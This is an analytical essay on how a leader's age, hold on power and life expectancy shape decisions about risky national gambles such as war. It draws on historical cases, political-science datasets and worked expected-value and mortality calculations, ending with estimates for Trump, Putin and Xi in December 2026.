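# Leader age, tenure security and time horizons in decisions about high-stakes gambles

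## Leaders' time horizons and large national gambles

A person's time horizon is how far into the future they care about the consequences of their choices. The time horizons of heads of government matter to everyone else because some of their decisions, such as going to war, building a nuclear arsenal or setting the pace of a dangerous technology, have effects that outlast them. Such a decision is a high-stakes gamble when it could bring the whole country either a large gain or a large loss that would be very hard to reverse. Political scientists have studied whether a leader's age, hold on power and electoral calendar make such gambles more or less likely.

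Austria-Hungary's decision to fight Serbia in July 1914 shows how much a leader's stake in a war can differ from his country's. Emperor Franz Joseph was a few weeks short of 84 when he made it. He had recovered from his first serious illness that spring, according to Höbelt (2015), in *Francis Joseph I, Emperor of Austria*. He died in November 1916 with the war undecided, and his subjects lived with the later consequences. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online puts deaths in the Austro-Hungarian armed forces at 1,213,368, and the empire fell apart in October and November 1918, as the Habsburg history *Downfall and rebirth* recounts.

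The case that old age made Franz Joseph reckless is thin. Höbelt rejects the claim that the emperor did not understand what he was signing, and attributes the decision to frustration. Austria had mobilized repeatedly during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, which it could hardly afford, and in October 1913 Franz Joseph let it be known that next time the empire would either look away or fight. He had also taken similar risks long before he was old. He authorized an ultimatum to Piedmont at 28 and risked war with Prussia at 35, and both ended in defeat.

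Franz Joseph may also have been motivated by concern for his dynasty's honour, which would matter beyond his own death. He regarded the murder of his heir at Sarajevo as an attack on that honour, according to *Franz Joseph*, an online history of the monarchy. Historians disagree about when he made his well-known remark that if the empire had to go under, it should at least do so honourably. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, connects it with the decision of 1914, while Höbelt places it firmly in the spring of 1915. The date matters because if he said it before the war, he had accepted ruin as a possible outcome, but nine months in he may only have been making the best of it.

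### Office, life and legacy

A leader has at least two time horizons and perhaps a third. The office horizon is how long the leader can expect to stay in power. Consequences that come after that may count for less, since the leader will no longer direct the response to them or get political credit. The life horizon is how long the leader can expect to live. The legacy horizon covers whatever the leader cares about after death, such as children, a party, a dynasty or a place in history. Some leaders have a very long one, and others seem to have none.

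A leader's horizons for office, life and legacy can differ widely. A president of 50 in a final term may have two years left in office and thirty-five left to live. For a hereditary monarch, office and life normally end on the same day. Franz Joseph had a short horizon for both, but a long one for legacy if he cared about the dynasty's honour as much as he seems to have. A leader with a long legacy horizon may be cautious in order to hand on an inheritance intact, or may risk that inheritance to win posterity's admiration.

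Removal risk is the chance that a leader loses office in a given year, and tenure security is how likely the leader is to stay in office over a given period. If removal risk stays at 10 per cent a year, the chance of lasting five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The manner of removal also matters. Removal is regular when a leader loses office under the established rules, such as through an election, a term limit or a party vote, and forcible when it involves force or the threat of force, as in a coup, a revolt or an invasion.

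### Impatience, short survival and taste for risk

People often explain a leader's gamble by saying that he "did not care about the future". That phrase runs together three separate things.

The economists Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will ever arrive. They use "time preference" only for impatience, the preference for having a benefit now over having it later. The Scottish economist John Rae described a separate effect of short life expectancy in 1834, observing that people in safe occupations and healthy countries tend to be frugal, while "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". Rae also identified an opposing influence, the wish to leave something to others, which is close to a ruler's legacy horizon.

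The standard formula hides the difference. In the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, a person gives an outcome *k* years away the weight

D(k) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^k

where ρ is the yearly discount rate. Imagine an impatient leader who is sure of living for decades but discounts the future at 11 per cent a year. An outcome ten years off gets a weight of about 0.35. Now imagine a frail leader with no impatience at all, who has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year and cares only about what happens in his own lifetime. His weight for the same outcome is 0.9 to the tenth power, which is also about 0.35. An observer who saw only their decisions could not tell them apart. But give both of them a medicine that removes the yearly risk of death, and the frail leader's weight rises to 1 while the impatient leader's stays where it was. Any argument about how longer lives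 would change rulers' choices depends on which of these two people is in charge.

Taste for risk is separate from time preference. People differ in whether they would choose a sure gain tomorrow or an even chance of twice as much or nothing, also tomorrow, even though the timing is the same. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found that their subjects' choices violated the standard model, which combines discounting with the ordinary treatment of risk, but were consistent with an outsized preference for certainty. A leader who looks short-sighted may only prefer certain outcomes, which tend to be the nearer ones.

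None of this gives an analyst a specific discount rate to use. Frederick and colleagues report "spectacular variation" in measured rates, both across and within studies, and Samuelson himself called it arbitrary to assume that people behave as his formula describes. Political scientists have done little to fill this gap. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, complain that most of their colleagues have borrowed the economists' basic model without developing it further. The formula is best used to make analysts specify which years count and why.

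### Two common beliefs

Much everyday talk about dangerous leaders rests on two beliefs. One is that old leaders gamble because they want a great achievement before they die and won't be around to face the consequences of failure. The other is that insecure leaders gamble because they have little to lose, since only a success can save a leader who is about to lose power.

Argentina's military junta closely fits the belief that insecure leaders are more willing to gamble. In the spring of 1982, tens of thousands of people filled the main square of Buenos Aires to demand elections. On April 2 the junta invaded the Falkland Islands, and eight days later its head, General Leopoldo Galtieri, addressed cheering crowds in the same square. According to the Buenos Aires Times, the invasion hastened the dictatorship's end. The case therefore also shows why an insecure leader might hold back, since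 a failed gamble can make a likely fall from power certain.

The evidence on both beliefs is mixed, and some of it points the opposite way. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza (2009) judged that decades of research had still produced only weak empirical support for the idea that leaders start conflicts to escape trouble at home. This should not be very surprising, because a short horizon cuts off late losses, which makes a gamble look more attractive, but also cuts off late gains. An 80-year-old leader, for example, may not live to see the late harm from a failed project or the benefits of a slow success.

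### How researchers observe leaders and gambles

Researchers can't run experiments on heads of state, so they combine records of confrontations between countries with records of who was in charge. They usually treat each year of a leader's tenure as one observation, recording the leader's age, time in office and apparent risk of removal, and whether the country got into a confrontation that year. They then compare the rates of confrontation, controlling for factors such as military power and type of government. Leaders at risk of removal may start crises, but causation can also run the other way, since a crisis may threaten a leader's hold on office.

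The most familiar list of confrontations between states is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another. Disputes range from verbal threats to combat, and the worst grow into wars. They are fairly common; the project counted around 300 between 1993 and 2001 alone.

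The quality of the list is disputed. Gibler and Miller (2023) say they found "an overwhelming number of errors" in it, sent corrections to the project, and then built their own dataset. Their research group's download page, *Data User Agreement*, also separates out disputes that entered the original list only because a government protested about the treatment of private citizens, without any military action. Counting such a protest as risk-taking by a leader would be a measurement error.

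The International Crisis Behavior Project uses stricter criteria. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) count a case as a crisis only if a state's decision makers see a threat to basic values, know that they have limited time to respond, and think it highly probable that military hostilities will follow. Because this definition starts from what decision makers believed, the crisis data are better suited to questions about leaders' choices, but the sample is smaller. The project's *Version 16* has 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, with 1,131 entries for the states involved.

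The basic source on leaders is Archigos, a database for which Goemans and colleagues set out to identify who actually held power in each of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, regardless of title. They count Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, for instance, although someone else was president. For each leader, they record dates of birth and death, how he or she entered and left office, and what happened in the year after that. Version 4.1 of *Archigos* runs to the end of 2015. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection on leaders' survival that goes back to 1789.

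In the Archigos data, half of all leaders lasted 729 days or less, while the mean was 1,523 days because a minority stayed for decades. About 65 per cent left office by regular means and 19 per cent irregularly, mostly through domestic force, while another state deposed about 2 per cent. Only 6 per cent died in office of natural causes. Most leaders, unlike Franz Joseph, therefore have a shorter horizon in office than in life.

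The same data show that leaders can have more to fear than losing office. Of those who left in the regular manner, 93 per cent suffered no punishment in the following year. Of those who lost power irregularly, only 19 per cent went unpunished, while 43 per cent went into exile, 18 per cent went to prison and 20 per cent died. Goemans and colleagues suspect that studies of insecure leaders have given weak results partly because they treat losing office as the worst thing that can happen.

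The LEAD dataset covers leaders' backgrounds before they took power, on which Archigos has little information. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) describes more than twenty attributes of the world's leaders from 1875 to 2004, and the companion article *Introducing the LEAD Dataset* lists the main groups as military experience, childhood, education, family life and earlier occupation. These attributes help researchers distinguish the effects of age from those of lasting personal traits, a problem the emperor's record illustrates. If a leader was bold at both 28 and 83, a study that looks at him only at 83 will wrongly attribute his boldness to age. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that leaders' attributes matter for military conflict about as much as the international system or domestic institutions do, and at times more.

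All of these sources omit many relevant decisions. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Project Info* limits its subject to military-security crises since the end of the First World War, and the dispute list also covers only force and threats of force. Neither was built to capture decisions to start a secret weapons programme, ignore a warning about a pandemic, or let a risky technology go ahead. A leader who considers a gamble and turns it down usually leaves no entry. A plain count of disputes also gives July 1914 the same weight as a minor show of force at sea.

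The biggest gap in these records is gambles that could end a society. Countries have lost wars and empires have collapsed, but no leader in the records took a risk that destroyed modern civilization, and nobody would be left to compile the data if one had. Findings about disputes can suggest how age or insecurity affects a leader's willingness to use force. Applying them to a risk of that size is reasoning by analogy and deserves less confidence than the original findings.

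### Racing to advanced AI

Advanced AI raises the problem in a new form. A country races when it develops AI faster, and with less safety work, than it would without a rival. A head of government rarely builds the systems but can speed up the work with money, electricity and looser rules, or slow it down by requiring tests first. The hoped-for gain is a lead in military and economic strength. It may also include life extension, meaning medicine that adds many years of healthy life by slowing or reversing ageing, which would benefit the leader personally. The possible losses include widely available new weapons and AI systems that people can no longer control. A leader who slows down alone may only give the rival the lead, so two leaders with identical time horizons could choose differently if they expect different things from their rivals.

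### Judging a particular leader

An assessment should begin with what the country and the leader could each gain or lose from the gamble, and in which year. The next step is to estimate how long the leader is likely to rule and to live, and whether he or she shows any sign of caring about what happens afterwards. The assessor can then use research on age, insecure tenure and elections to adjust the estimate up or down. If the leader has real hopes of a much longer life, the life horizon needs revising, as does the weight given to late gains and losses. The last step is to compare the leader with the citizens, many of whom are younger and will have to live with the result for longer.

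## Setting out the gamble as the leader faces it

To predict whether a leader will take a gamble, an analyst should describe the decision twice, once for the country and once for the leader. The first description lists the possible outcomes, the probability of each, and how good or bad each would be for the population. The second uses the same outcomes and probabilities but values each outcome by its effect on the leader, starting with whether he would stay in office.

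Take a war with a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.7 chance of failure. Success is worth 100 to the country, in whatever units, and failure costs it 200. The expected value is

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 200 = −110

so the country should stay out. Now suppose that the leader cares only about keeping office, that victory would make him safe, and that defeat would certainly bring him down. If he fights, his chance of surviving is 0.3. If he stays at peace, it is whatever it was already, and he does better by fighting whenever that figure is below 0.3. A leader with a 0.2 chance of surviving at peace will fight. A leader with a 0.9 chance will refuse, because war would cut his chances by two thirds.

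The leader's calculation leaves out the country's gain and loss. If defeat cost the country 2,000 instead of 200, the leader with a 0.2 chance of keeping office at peace would still fight. Chiozza and Goemans explain in *Peace through Insecurity* that a leader who expects to fall soon has few days in office left to lose, which limits how much war can punish him. The secure leader can fail the country in the opposite way, by refusing a gamble that favors it. If failure would end his career, he turns down a venture with a 0.8 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.2 chance of losing 50, even though it is worth 70 to the country on average. He refuses because his chance of keeping office would fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

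Few leaders care only about office, and a little concern for the country changes the result. Suppose keeping office is worth B to the leader, and he feels a fraction w of the country's gains and losses. For the leader on 0.2, war adds 0.1 × B and subtracts 110 × w, so he fights only if B is more than 1,100 times w. Office must be worth more than 11 units to him if w is 1 per cent, and more than 1,100 units, or eleven times the country's whole gain from victory, if w is 100 per cent. Anyone who predicts that a failing leader will gamble also assumes that he cares much more about office than about the country.

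### How punishing failure leads to gambling for resurrection

A leader gambles for resurrection when he takes a risk that is bad for the country because only a success can save him. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, derive this behavior from the difficulty voters have in judging a decision to fight. A head of government usually knows much more about a foreign conflict than voters do, and even he can't be sure of the outcome. Voters can't tell whether his decision was sensible when he made it, so they have to judge him by how the war turns out. Removing leaders whose wars go badly deters reckless ones, but it also means voters sometimes remove a competent leader who chose well and was unlucky.

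The same rule gives a leader a reason to prolong a war he is losing. He knows that he will lose office if he stops on the present terms. Only an improvement in the war can keep him in office, so he carries on, although a well-informed public would want to stop.

This result concerns a war already under way, and other scholars have used the same reasoning to explain why leaders start wars. Winning would solve the main problem of a leader who is losing a war, but it might not help one who is in trouble over prices or a scandal. Chiozza and Goemans state explicitly that, for a leader to gain from starting a war, victory must lower his chance of losing office compared with staying at peace. Goemans (2008) notes in *Which Way Out?* that Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections after winning wars. If victory gave the leader in the example only a 0.6 chance of staying in office,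 fighting would leave him with a 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 chance, so even the leader with a 0.2 chance at peace would not fight. When Chiozza and Goemans tested the model on leaders from 1919 to 1992, they found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start crises.

The secure leader's refusal also depends on the assumption that defeat would ruin him. Chiozza and Goemans describe an opposing argument by the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson that secure leaders are more willing to start wars because they have enough support to survive a defeat. Suppose a leader has a 0.95 chance of staying in office at peace, 0.98 after a victory and 0.93 after a defeat. With the same odds of victory as before, going to war gives him a 0.945 chance, almost the same as at peace. Fear of losing office no longer restrains him, so anything else he wants from the war can decide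 whether he fights.

The argument also works when everyone, including voters, knows the odds, as in the model Goemans and Fey (2008) build in *Risky but Rational*. The leader needs the backing of more than half of the people who can keep him in power, and each is more likely to back him the better the conflict turns out. These supporters can't credibly promise to keep a leader who does badly.

Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, and each of 100 supporters independently backs the leader with a probability equal to the score. A certain outcome of 0.4 gives him about a 2 per cent chance of a majority, while an even chance of 0.2 or 0.6, which has the same average, gives him about 49 per cent. If he is already at 0.6, his chance is about 97 per cent, and an even chance of 0.4 or 0.8 would reduce it to about 51 per cent. The same leader, with no special taste for danger, therefore wants risk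 when things are going badly and avoids it when they are going well, so an analyst who attributes the first choice to a reckless character will get the second one wrong.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. They argue that German leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. The case fits the model well, but Goemans and Fey chose it as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often leaders behave this way.

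### When the gains and losses arrive

The war example leaves out time. A leader who faces a 10 per cent risk of removal each year has a 59 per cent chance of still ruling after five years and a 35 per cent chance after ten. If he cares about the country's fortunes only while he is in power, he weights gains and losses in those years by the same percentages.

Consider a gamble with an even chance of gaining 240 or losing 200. The expected gain is 120 and the expected loss is 100, so the country gains 20 on average. The table shows the gamble's value to three leaders who differ only in their removal risk. "Early" means after one year and "late" means after ten. The leaders are not impatient, and the gamble does not affect their hold on power.

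| Timing | 1% yearly removal risk | 10% yearly removal risk | 30% yearly removal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain early, loss early | +20 | +18 | +14 |
| Gain early, loss late | +28 | +73 | +81 |
| Gain late, loss early | +10 | −48 | −67 |
| Gain late, loss late | +18 | +7 | +1 |

A short horizon makes the gamble more attractive when the gain comes early and the loss comes late. The original war is worth −110 to the country. If the benefits of success arrived after one year but the costs of failure only after ten, the leader with a 1 per cent removal risk would value it at −97, and the one with a 10 per cent risk at −22. The leader with a 30 per cent risk would value it at +17 and go ahead.

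If the loss comes early and the gain late, a short horizon has the opposite effect. A secret weapons programme, for example, might take ten years to produce anything but bring sanctions almost at once. Of the three leaders, only the most secure would accept a gamble with this timing, although it is equally good for the country in each case. Insecurity here makes a leader more cautious than the country's interests justify.

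When the gain and loss arrive together, the leader's time horizon changes the size of the gamble's value to him but not its sign. If both come late, the leader with a 30 per cent removal risk values the whole gamble at less than one unit. He has almost no stake in getting the decision right, so the chance to do an ally a minor favour could decide it.

Treating the risk of removal as constant is a simplification. A president who must leave in exactly two years gives full weight to the first two years and, if he cares only about his time in office, none to the third. He can then benefit more from delaying a loss from month 23 to month 25 than from halving it.

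### Rulers who plunder and rulers who invest

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson used the same reasoning about time to explain why some dictators ruin their countries and others develop them. He started from the puzzle of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily, yet seems to have been more welcome to most of them than roving bandits were. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A "stationary bandit" who expects to tax the same people next year gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile and by keeping other thieves away.

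That restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. He also gains by defaulting on his debts and printing money, since the inflation comes later. Suppose he could seize a factory and sell it for 100, or leave it alone and collect 8 a year in tax for as long as he rules. If his risk of removal is 10 per cent a year, he can expect nine more payments, or 72, so he seizes it. If the risk is 5 per cent, he can expect nineteen, or 152, so he leaves it alone. In the terms of the table, seizure brings an early gain and a late loss, while investment costs money early and pays late.

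Olson adds that the damage can begin before an autocrat seizes anything. No court can hold him to a promise, and his subjects know that a plot or the lack of an heir could shorten his horizon at any time, so they invest less even while he is behaving well.

Olson and three colleagues later tested the theory in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). They report a strong relationship between an autocrat's time in power and the security of property and contracts. But the years an autocrat has served are a poor guide to the years he has left, since one who took power at 50 and has ruled for thirty years may not have many more. The causation may also run the other way, with respect for property helping rulers stay in power longer.

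Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2022), in *No country for old men*, come closer to measuring the horizon itself. Their model predicts that economic growth slows when a dictator becomes more likely to die or lose power, because either shortens his horizon. Data on dictators from 116 countries supported the prediction. The analysis controls for lasting differences between dictators, which addresses the objection that those who reach old age in office may have been unusual all along. It is harder to rule out that growth slows because an ageing dictator is ill or tired.

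The evidence on property rights is less consistent. Polishchuk (2015), in *Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership*, cites one study that found less secure property in countries with less government turnover, and another that linked an autocrat's longer tenure with better institutions. Olson's argument plausibly describes one incentive among several, but none of these studies measures willingness to go to war. Olson himself believed that most of the cost of autocratic rule came from rulers' appetites for military power, prestige and larger domains. A secure ruler can have those appetites too, and he has more time to enjoy a conquest.

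### Punishment after losing office

The answer to the war example can change when the leader also weighs the punishment that often follows a forcible removal. Goemans puts the risk of exile, prison or death at about 8 per cent after a regular removal and 80 per cent after a forcible one.

Suppose keeping office is worth 1 to the leader, quiet retirement 0 and punishment −1, and that defeat in war would lead to forcible removal. Going to war is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.26. A prime minister with a 0.2 chance of surviving the next election has only a 0.08 chance of punishment if she stays at peace and loses the election, so peace is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.08 ≈ 0.14. She refuses the war, and would do so even if she were certain to lose the election.

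A dictator who expects a coup may have the same 0.2 chance of surviving. If he falls, he has an 80 per cent chance of being punished, whether he kept the peace or lost a war. Peace is therefore worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.44 to him, so war is the better option, and by a wider margin than when only office was at stake. The threat of severe punishment deters a leader from gambling if the gamble would expose him to it, but encourages him to gamble if he is likely to be punished anyway. Goemans concludes that the logic of diversionary war, a foreign conflict that a leader starts to win support or shift blame at home, holds only for leaders who fear forcible removal.

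Starting a war can also help such a leader before anyone has won it, because he can send potential plotters to the front. Goemans gives the example of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, who faced a revolt in his own army in 1978. Surviving rebels fled to Tanzania, and war between the two countries began when Amin sent soldiers after them. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where they themselves had not fought. Their commanders concluded that Amin's side had executed mutineers and tried to pass them off as battle deaths. A model that counts only victory and defeat would leave out this motive for war.

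In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) argue that leaders concede more for peace when losing office has milder consequences and when the outcome of the dispute has less effect on whether they stay in office. A leader who can retire safely risks less by signing an unpopular settlement.

### Legacy and descendants

A leader with a short horizon gives more weight to late outcomes if he cares about what happens after he has gone. Suppose the leader with a 30 per cent removal risk gives outcomes after his departure half as much weight as those during his rule. The war with early gains and late losses, which he valued at +17, is now worth −46 to him, and he refuses it. The gamble with an early loss and a late gain improves from −67 to −23. He still turns it down, but a somewhat larger gain would now persuade him.

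Olson thought that hereditary rule could have this effect. A king who expects his child to succeed him, and cares about the succession, has a reason to protect the country's future income, so his subjects have a reason to want him to live long. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies and finds that the monarchies protect property relatively well, which it attributes partly to dynastic succession. Monarchies differ from other autocracies in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having an heir.

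A desire for fame can instead encourage the gamble. A leader who wants a place in history may expect to be forgotten after a quiet term, which he rates at 0, and rate a triumph at 1. If he rates a failed attempt at greatness above about −0.43, the war with a 0.3 chance of success appeals to him even if his office is safe. This resembles gambling for resurrection, with his reputation at stake instead of his job. Before treating "legacy" as a restraint, an analyst should find out how the leader thinks later generations would judge a failure.

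### Mistakes that reverse the answer

A short horizon gives a leader a reason to gamble for resurrection only if success could lengthen it. The most common mistake is to treat every short horizon as a reason for risk. A president barred by a term limit from standing again leaves office on the same day whether he wins or loses a war, unless victory would let him abolish the limit. Victory wouldn't extend a dying king's life either. Neither leader has the motive in the model, and a late payoff is worth little to either unless he cares about what comes after him. This would change only if the gamble's prize could itself prolong the leader's life, as some people hope medicine developed with AI will do.

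Another mistake is to compare the gamble with the leader's position today instead of with what will happen if the leader declines it. A prime minister who is popular now may still expect to fall when a scandal breaks next month, so her chance of surviving without the gamble is low. The same applies when judging the gamble for the country. If a rival will act anyway, as in a race to build advanced AI, the comparison should include what the country will lose by standing still.

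Analysts can also easily use the wrong horizon. A middle-aged president in her final term will probably be alive when the late losses arrive, and may face prosecution or disgrace because of them. If analysts considered only her remaining time in office, they would think her far freer to gamble than she is.

Counting one horizon twice can produce the same error. An analyst who sees a leader making short-sighted choices may conclude that he is impatient, and then discount again for his removal risk, even though that risk may fully explain the choices. The war with early gains and late losses was worth −22 to the leader with a 10 per cent removal risk. Applying the 10 per cent twice raises that value to about +7, so the analyst would predict that the leader starts a war he would actually refuse.

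## Estimating how long a leader will rule and live

The examples above use invented removal risks to show how the calculation works. For a real leader, an analyst has to estimate these risks from records of how past leaders lost power. The analyst has to estimate the risk of death separately, starting from a life table.

### The risk of losing office

The best starting point is a base rate, the share of comparable leaders who lose office in a typical year. This rate varies widely by type of regime. *Elderhood and compliance* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2014) uses data on 149 countries between 1946 and 2001. The leader changed in 24 per cent of years under democracy, 14 per cent under military rule, about 6 per cent under single-party rule or monarchy, and 11 per cent in what the paper calls weakly institutionalized autocracies, where a civilian rules without the backing of a single party, an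 army or a royal family.

Researchers refine the base rate with a statistical model. For each year of a leader's tenure, they record whether the leader stayed in office, left by regular removal or left by forcible removal. They also record facts such as the type of regime, economic growth, unrest, the leader's age and time in office, and any conflicts the leader had started, won or lost. They then calculate how strongly each fact was associated with removal in the past. An analyst can enter the same facts for a current leader to get a probability for each kind of removal.

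Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict*, set out one version of such a model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × α × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the risk of removal after t years in office, and h₀(t) is the risk for a leader with average luck and no special circumstances. The x's are the facts about the leader and the β's are their estimated weights. The term α covers whatever the researchers could not measure about a country. It is above 1 where leaders fall more often than the recorded facts would predict. Each fact multiplies the risk. If a leader starts at 2 per cent a year, and a recession multiplies that by 1.5 and a rebellion by 2, he ends up at 6 per cent. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

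Regular and forcible removal need separate weights because they have different causes. Goemans found that international conflict barely changes a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly changes the risk of forcible removal. A model that combined the two would obscure this difference, and one that also included retirements and natural deaths would not distinguish coups from deaths by natural causes.

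Growth figures may be missing for the very years when governments collapsed, so dropping those years could make leaders look safer than they were. Chiozza and Goemans instead fill the gaps with plausible values five times and average the results. Their method also assumes that the risk of a coup is independent of the risk of regular removal. One of their two tests rejected that assumption for parliamentary democracies and for rich countries, although such tests often give conflicting results. The assumption is also doubtful in a shaky democracy, where generals have less reason to overthrow a president who is about to lose an election.

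Chiozza and Goemans put George W. Bush's risk of regular removal in 2003 at about 6 per cent and his risk of forcible removal at 0.2 per cent. By Goemans's averages, 8 per cent of leaders are punished after regular removal and 80 per cent after forcible removal. The yearly risk of punishment is therefore 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.002 × 0.8, or 0.64 per cent, and a quarter of that comes from forcible removal. The averages cover all kinds of countries and surely overstate the danger to a retiring American president. For a leader who faces a 5 per cent risk of removal by coup, the same calculation gives a 4 per cent risk of punishment from coups alone.

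The 6 per cent also needs some care because Bush faced no election in 2003 and a close one in November 2004, so his actual risk of losing office was very low for more than a year and then jumped. For any leader with a fixed term, an analyst should use the election calendar to time the risk, and the model or, better, opinion polls to estimate the chance of losing the election.

A ruler who has been in office for a long time is not necessarily secure. Chiozza and Goemans illustrate this by contrasting Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire with Suharto of Indonesia, who each held power for more than thirty years. An analyst who only counted years in office would have rated them equally secure in 1990. But Mobutu survived two invasions by exiled rebels in the 1970s and army mutinies in the 1990s while the economy shrank, and a rebellion drove him out in 1997. Suharto had three decades of mostly rapid growth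 before a financial crisis ended his rule in 1998.

A long reign can also result from luck. A ruler who faces a 5 per cent risk of removal every year has a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. Those who last that long face the same 5 per cent risk in the thirty-first year, so an analyst could not infer from their long tenure that they had become safer.

### The risk of death

It is a mistake to judge a leader's remaining years by national life expectancy at birth, as people often do. Life expectancy for Russian men was 68.04 years in 2023, according to figures compiled by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Vladimir Putin is 74, about six years past that figure, but this does not mean he is likely to die soon. The average includes men who died in infancy, youth and middle age, and he has already survived those stages.

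A life table gives the risk of dying at each age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023, gives men of 73 another 12.7 years on average, men of 74 another 12.1 and men of 80 another 8.5. For political purposes, the chance of living to a particular date is usually more useful than the average. Of 100,000 newborn boys, 50,785 would reach 80 at these rates and 44,998 would reach 82, so 89 per cent of men aged 80 would live at least two more years. More than a third of men aged 80 would reach 90.

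Rulers, however, are richer than the average man and have doctors close at hand. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* (Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues, 2022) compared 57,561 national politicians in 11 countries with members of the public of the same age, sex and period. In the most recent years, American politicians died at 0.56 times the rate of the public. The ratio was 0.45 in Italy and 0.84 in Switzerland. Applying the American ratio to a man of 80 lowers his risk of dying within a year from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent and raises his remaining life expectancy from 8.5 to about 11.7 years. These figures are only approximate for any one man of 80, because the ratio is an average over serving and former politicians of all ages.

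### Whether power ages people

The strain of leading a country might cancel out this adjustment. Photographs of presidents going grey have popularized the idea that they age at twice the normal rate. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky tested this idea in 2011 by subtracting two days from each US president's expected remaining life for every day in office. According to Medical Xpress' *Most US presidents live beyond average life expectancy* (2011), 23 of the 34 presidents who had died of natural causes outlived that prediction.

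Presidents are therefore unlikely to age twice as fast in office, but the result does not show that the presidency is harmless. HealthDay's *No Evidence to Show Shortened Life Span of U.S. Presidents* reports that the 34 presidents lived to 73.0 on average, while men of their age and era could expect to reach 73.3. Because the presidents were wealthy and mostly college-educated, they might have been expected to live longer than other men.

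*Do heads of government age more quickly?* (Olenski, Abola and Jena, 2015) compared 279 elected heads of government in 17 countries since 1722 with 261 runners-up who never held the post. The winners lived 4.4 fewer years after their last election, partly because they were almost four years older at the time. Adjusting for life expectancy reduced the gap to 2.7 years. The winners' death rate was 1.23 times that of the runners-up, with a margin of error from no difference to about 1.5 times.

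The two studies disagree mainly because Olshansky compared presidents with ordinary men, while Olenski and colleagues compared leaders with other ambitious politicians. Both findings would be true if high status lengthened life and holding the top job reduced that gain. The period also matters, because Clarke and colleagues found that politicians' death rates were close to the public's in the late nineteenth century and that their large advantage emerged only during the twentieth. Many of Olshansky's presidents died before that advantage had fully developed, so their lifespans probably understate how long a president today can expect to live.

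Borgschulte and Vogler (2017), in *Run For Your Life?*, cast doubt on the idea that holding office shortens leaders' lives. They compared candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost, since chance largely decides such close elections. Among candidates for US governor, senator and representative, the narrow winners lived over a year longer. Governors of states that were harder to run showed no sign of dying sooner. Candidates who won by large margins had shorter lives than those in close races, which could explain part of the gap that Olenski and colleagues found, since their sample included landslide winners. But a governor's job may be less punishing than a president's, and there have been too few heads of government to repeat the test on them.

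The disagreement makes little practical difference. If the penalty Olenski and colleagues found is real, an American leader's death rate would be about 0.69 times the public's (0.56 × 1.23), which is still substantially lower.

### Trump, Putin and Xi in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Donald Trump is 80, Vladimir Putin is 74 and Xi Jinping is 73. Trump's term ends at noon on 20 January 2029, just over two years away. The Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and he has been elected twice. Only a new constitutional amendment or successful defiance of the existing one would give him a third elected term.

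Putin began his fifth term on 7 May 2024, and it runs for six years, until May 2030. Russia's constitution limits a president to two terms, but under amendments made in 2020, the terms Putin had already served don't count. He can therefore stand again in 2030 and could rule until May 2036, when he would be 83.

Xi's power rests chiefly on his post as general secretary of the Communist Party, which comes up for renewal at the party congress due in autumn 2027. His term as state president runs until March 2028. China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and the party post has never had a formal limit, so the rules allow him to continue in both.

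The table gives the chance that each man dies before these dates. The first set of figures is based on the US mortality table for men and each leader's exact age. The second set multiplies the death rate by 0.56, the ratio for American politicians.

| Leader | Period ending | Chance of dying first, as for US men | Chance with politicians' ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump | January 2029, end of present term | 13% | 7% |
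| Putin | May 2030, end of present term | 12% | 7% |
| Putin | May 2036, end of a further term | 38% | 23% |
| Xi | March 2028, end of present presidential term | 4% | 2% |
| Xi | March 2033, end of a further presidential term | 22% | 13% |

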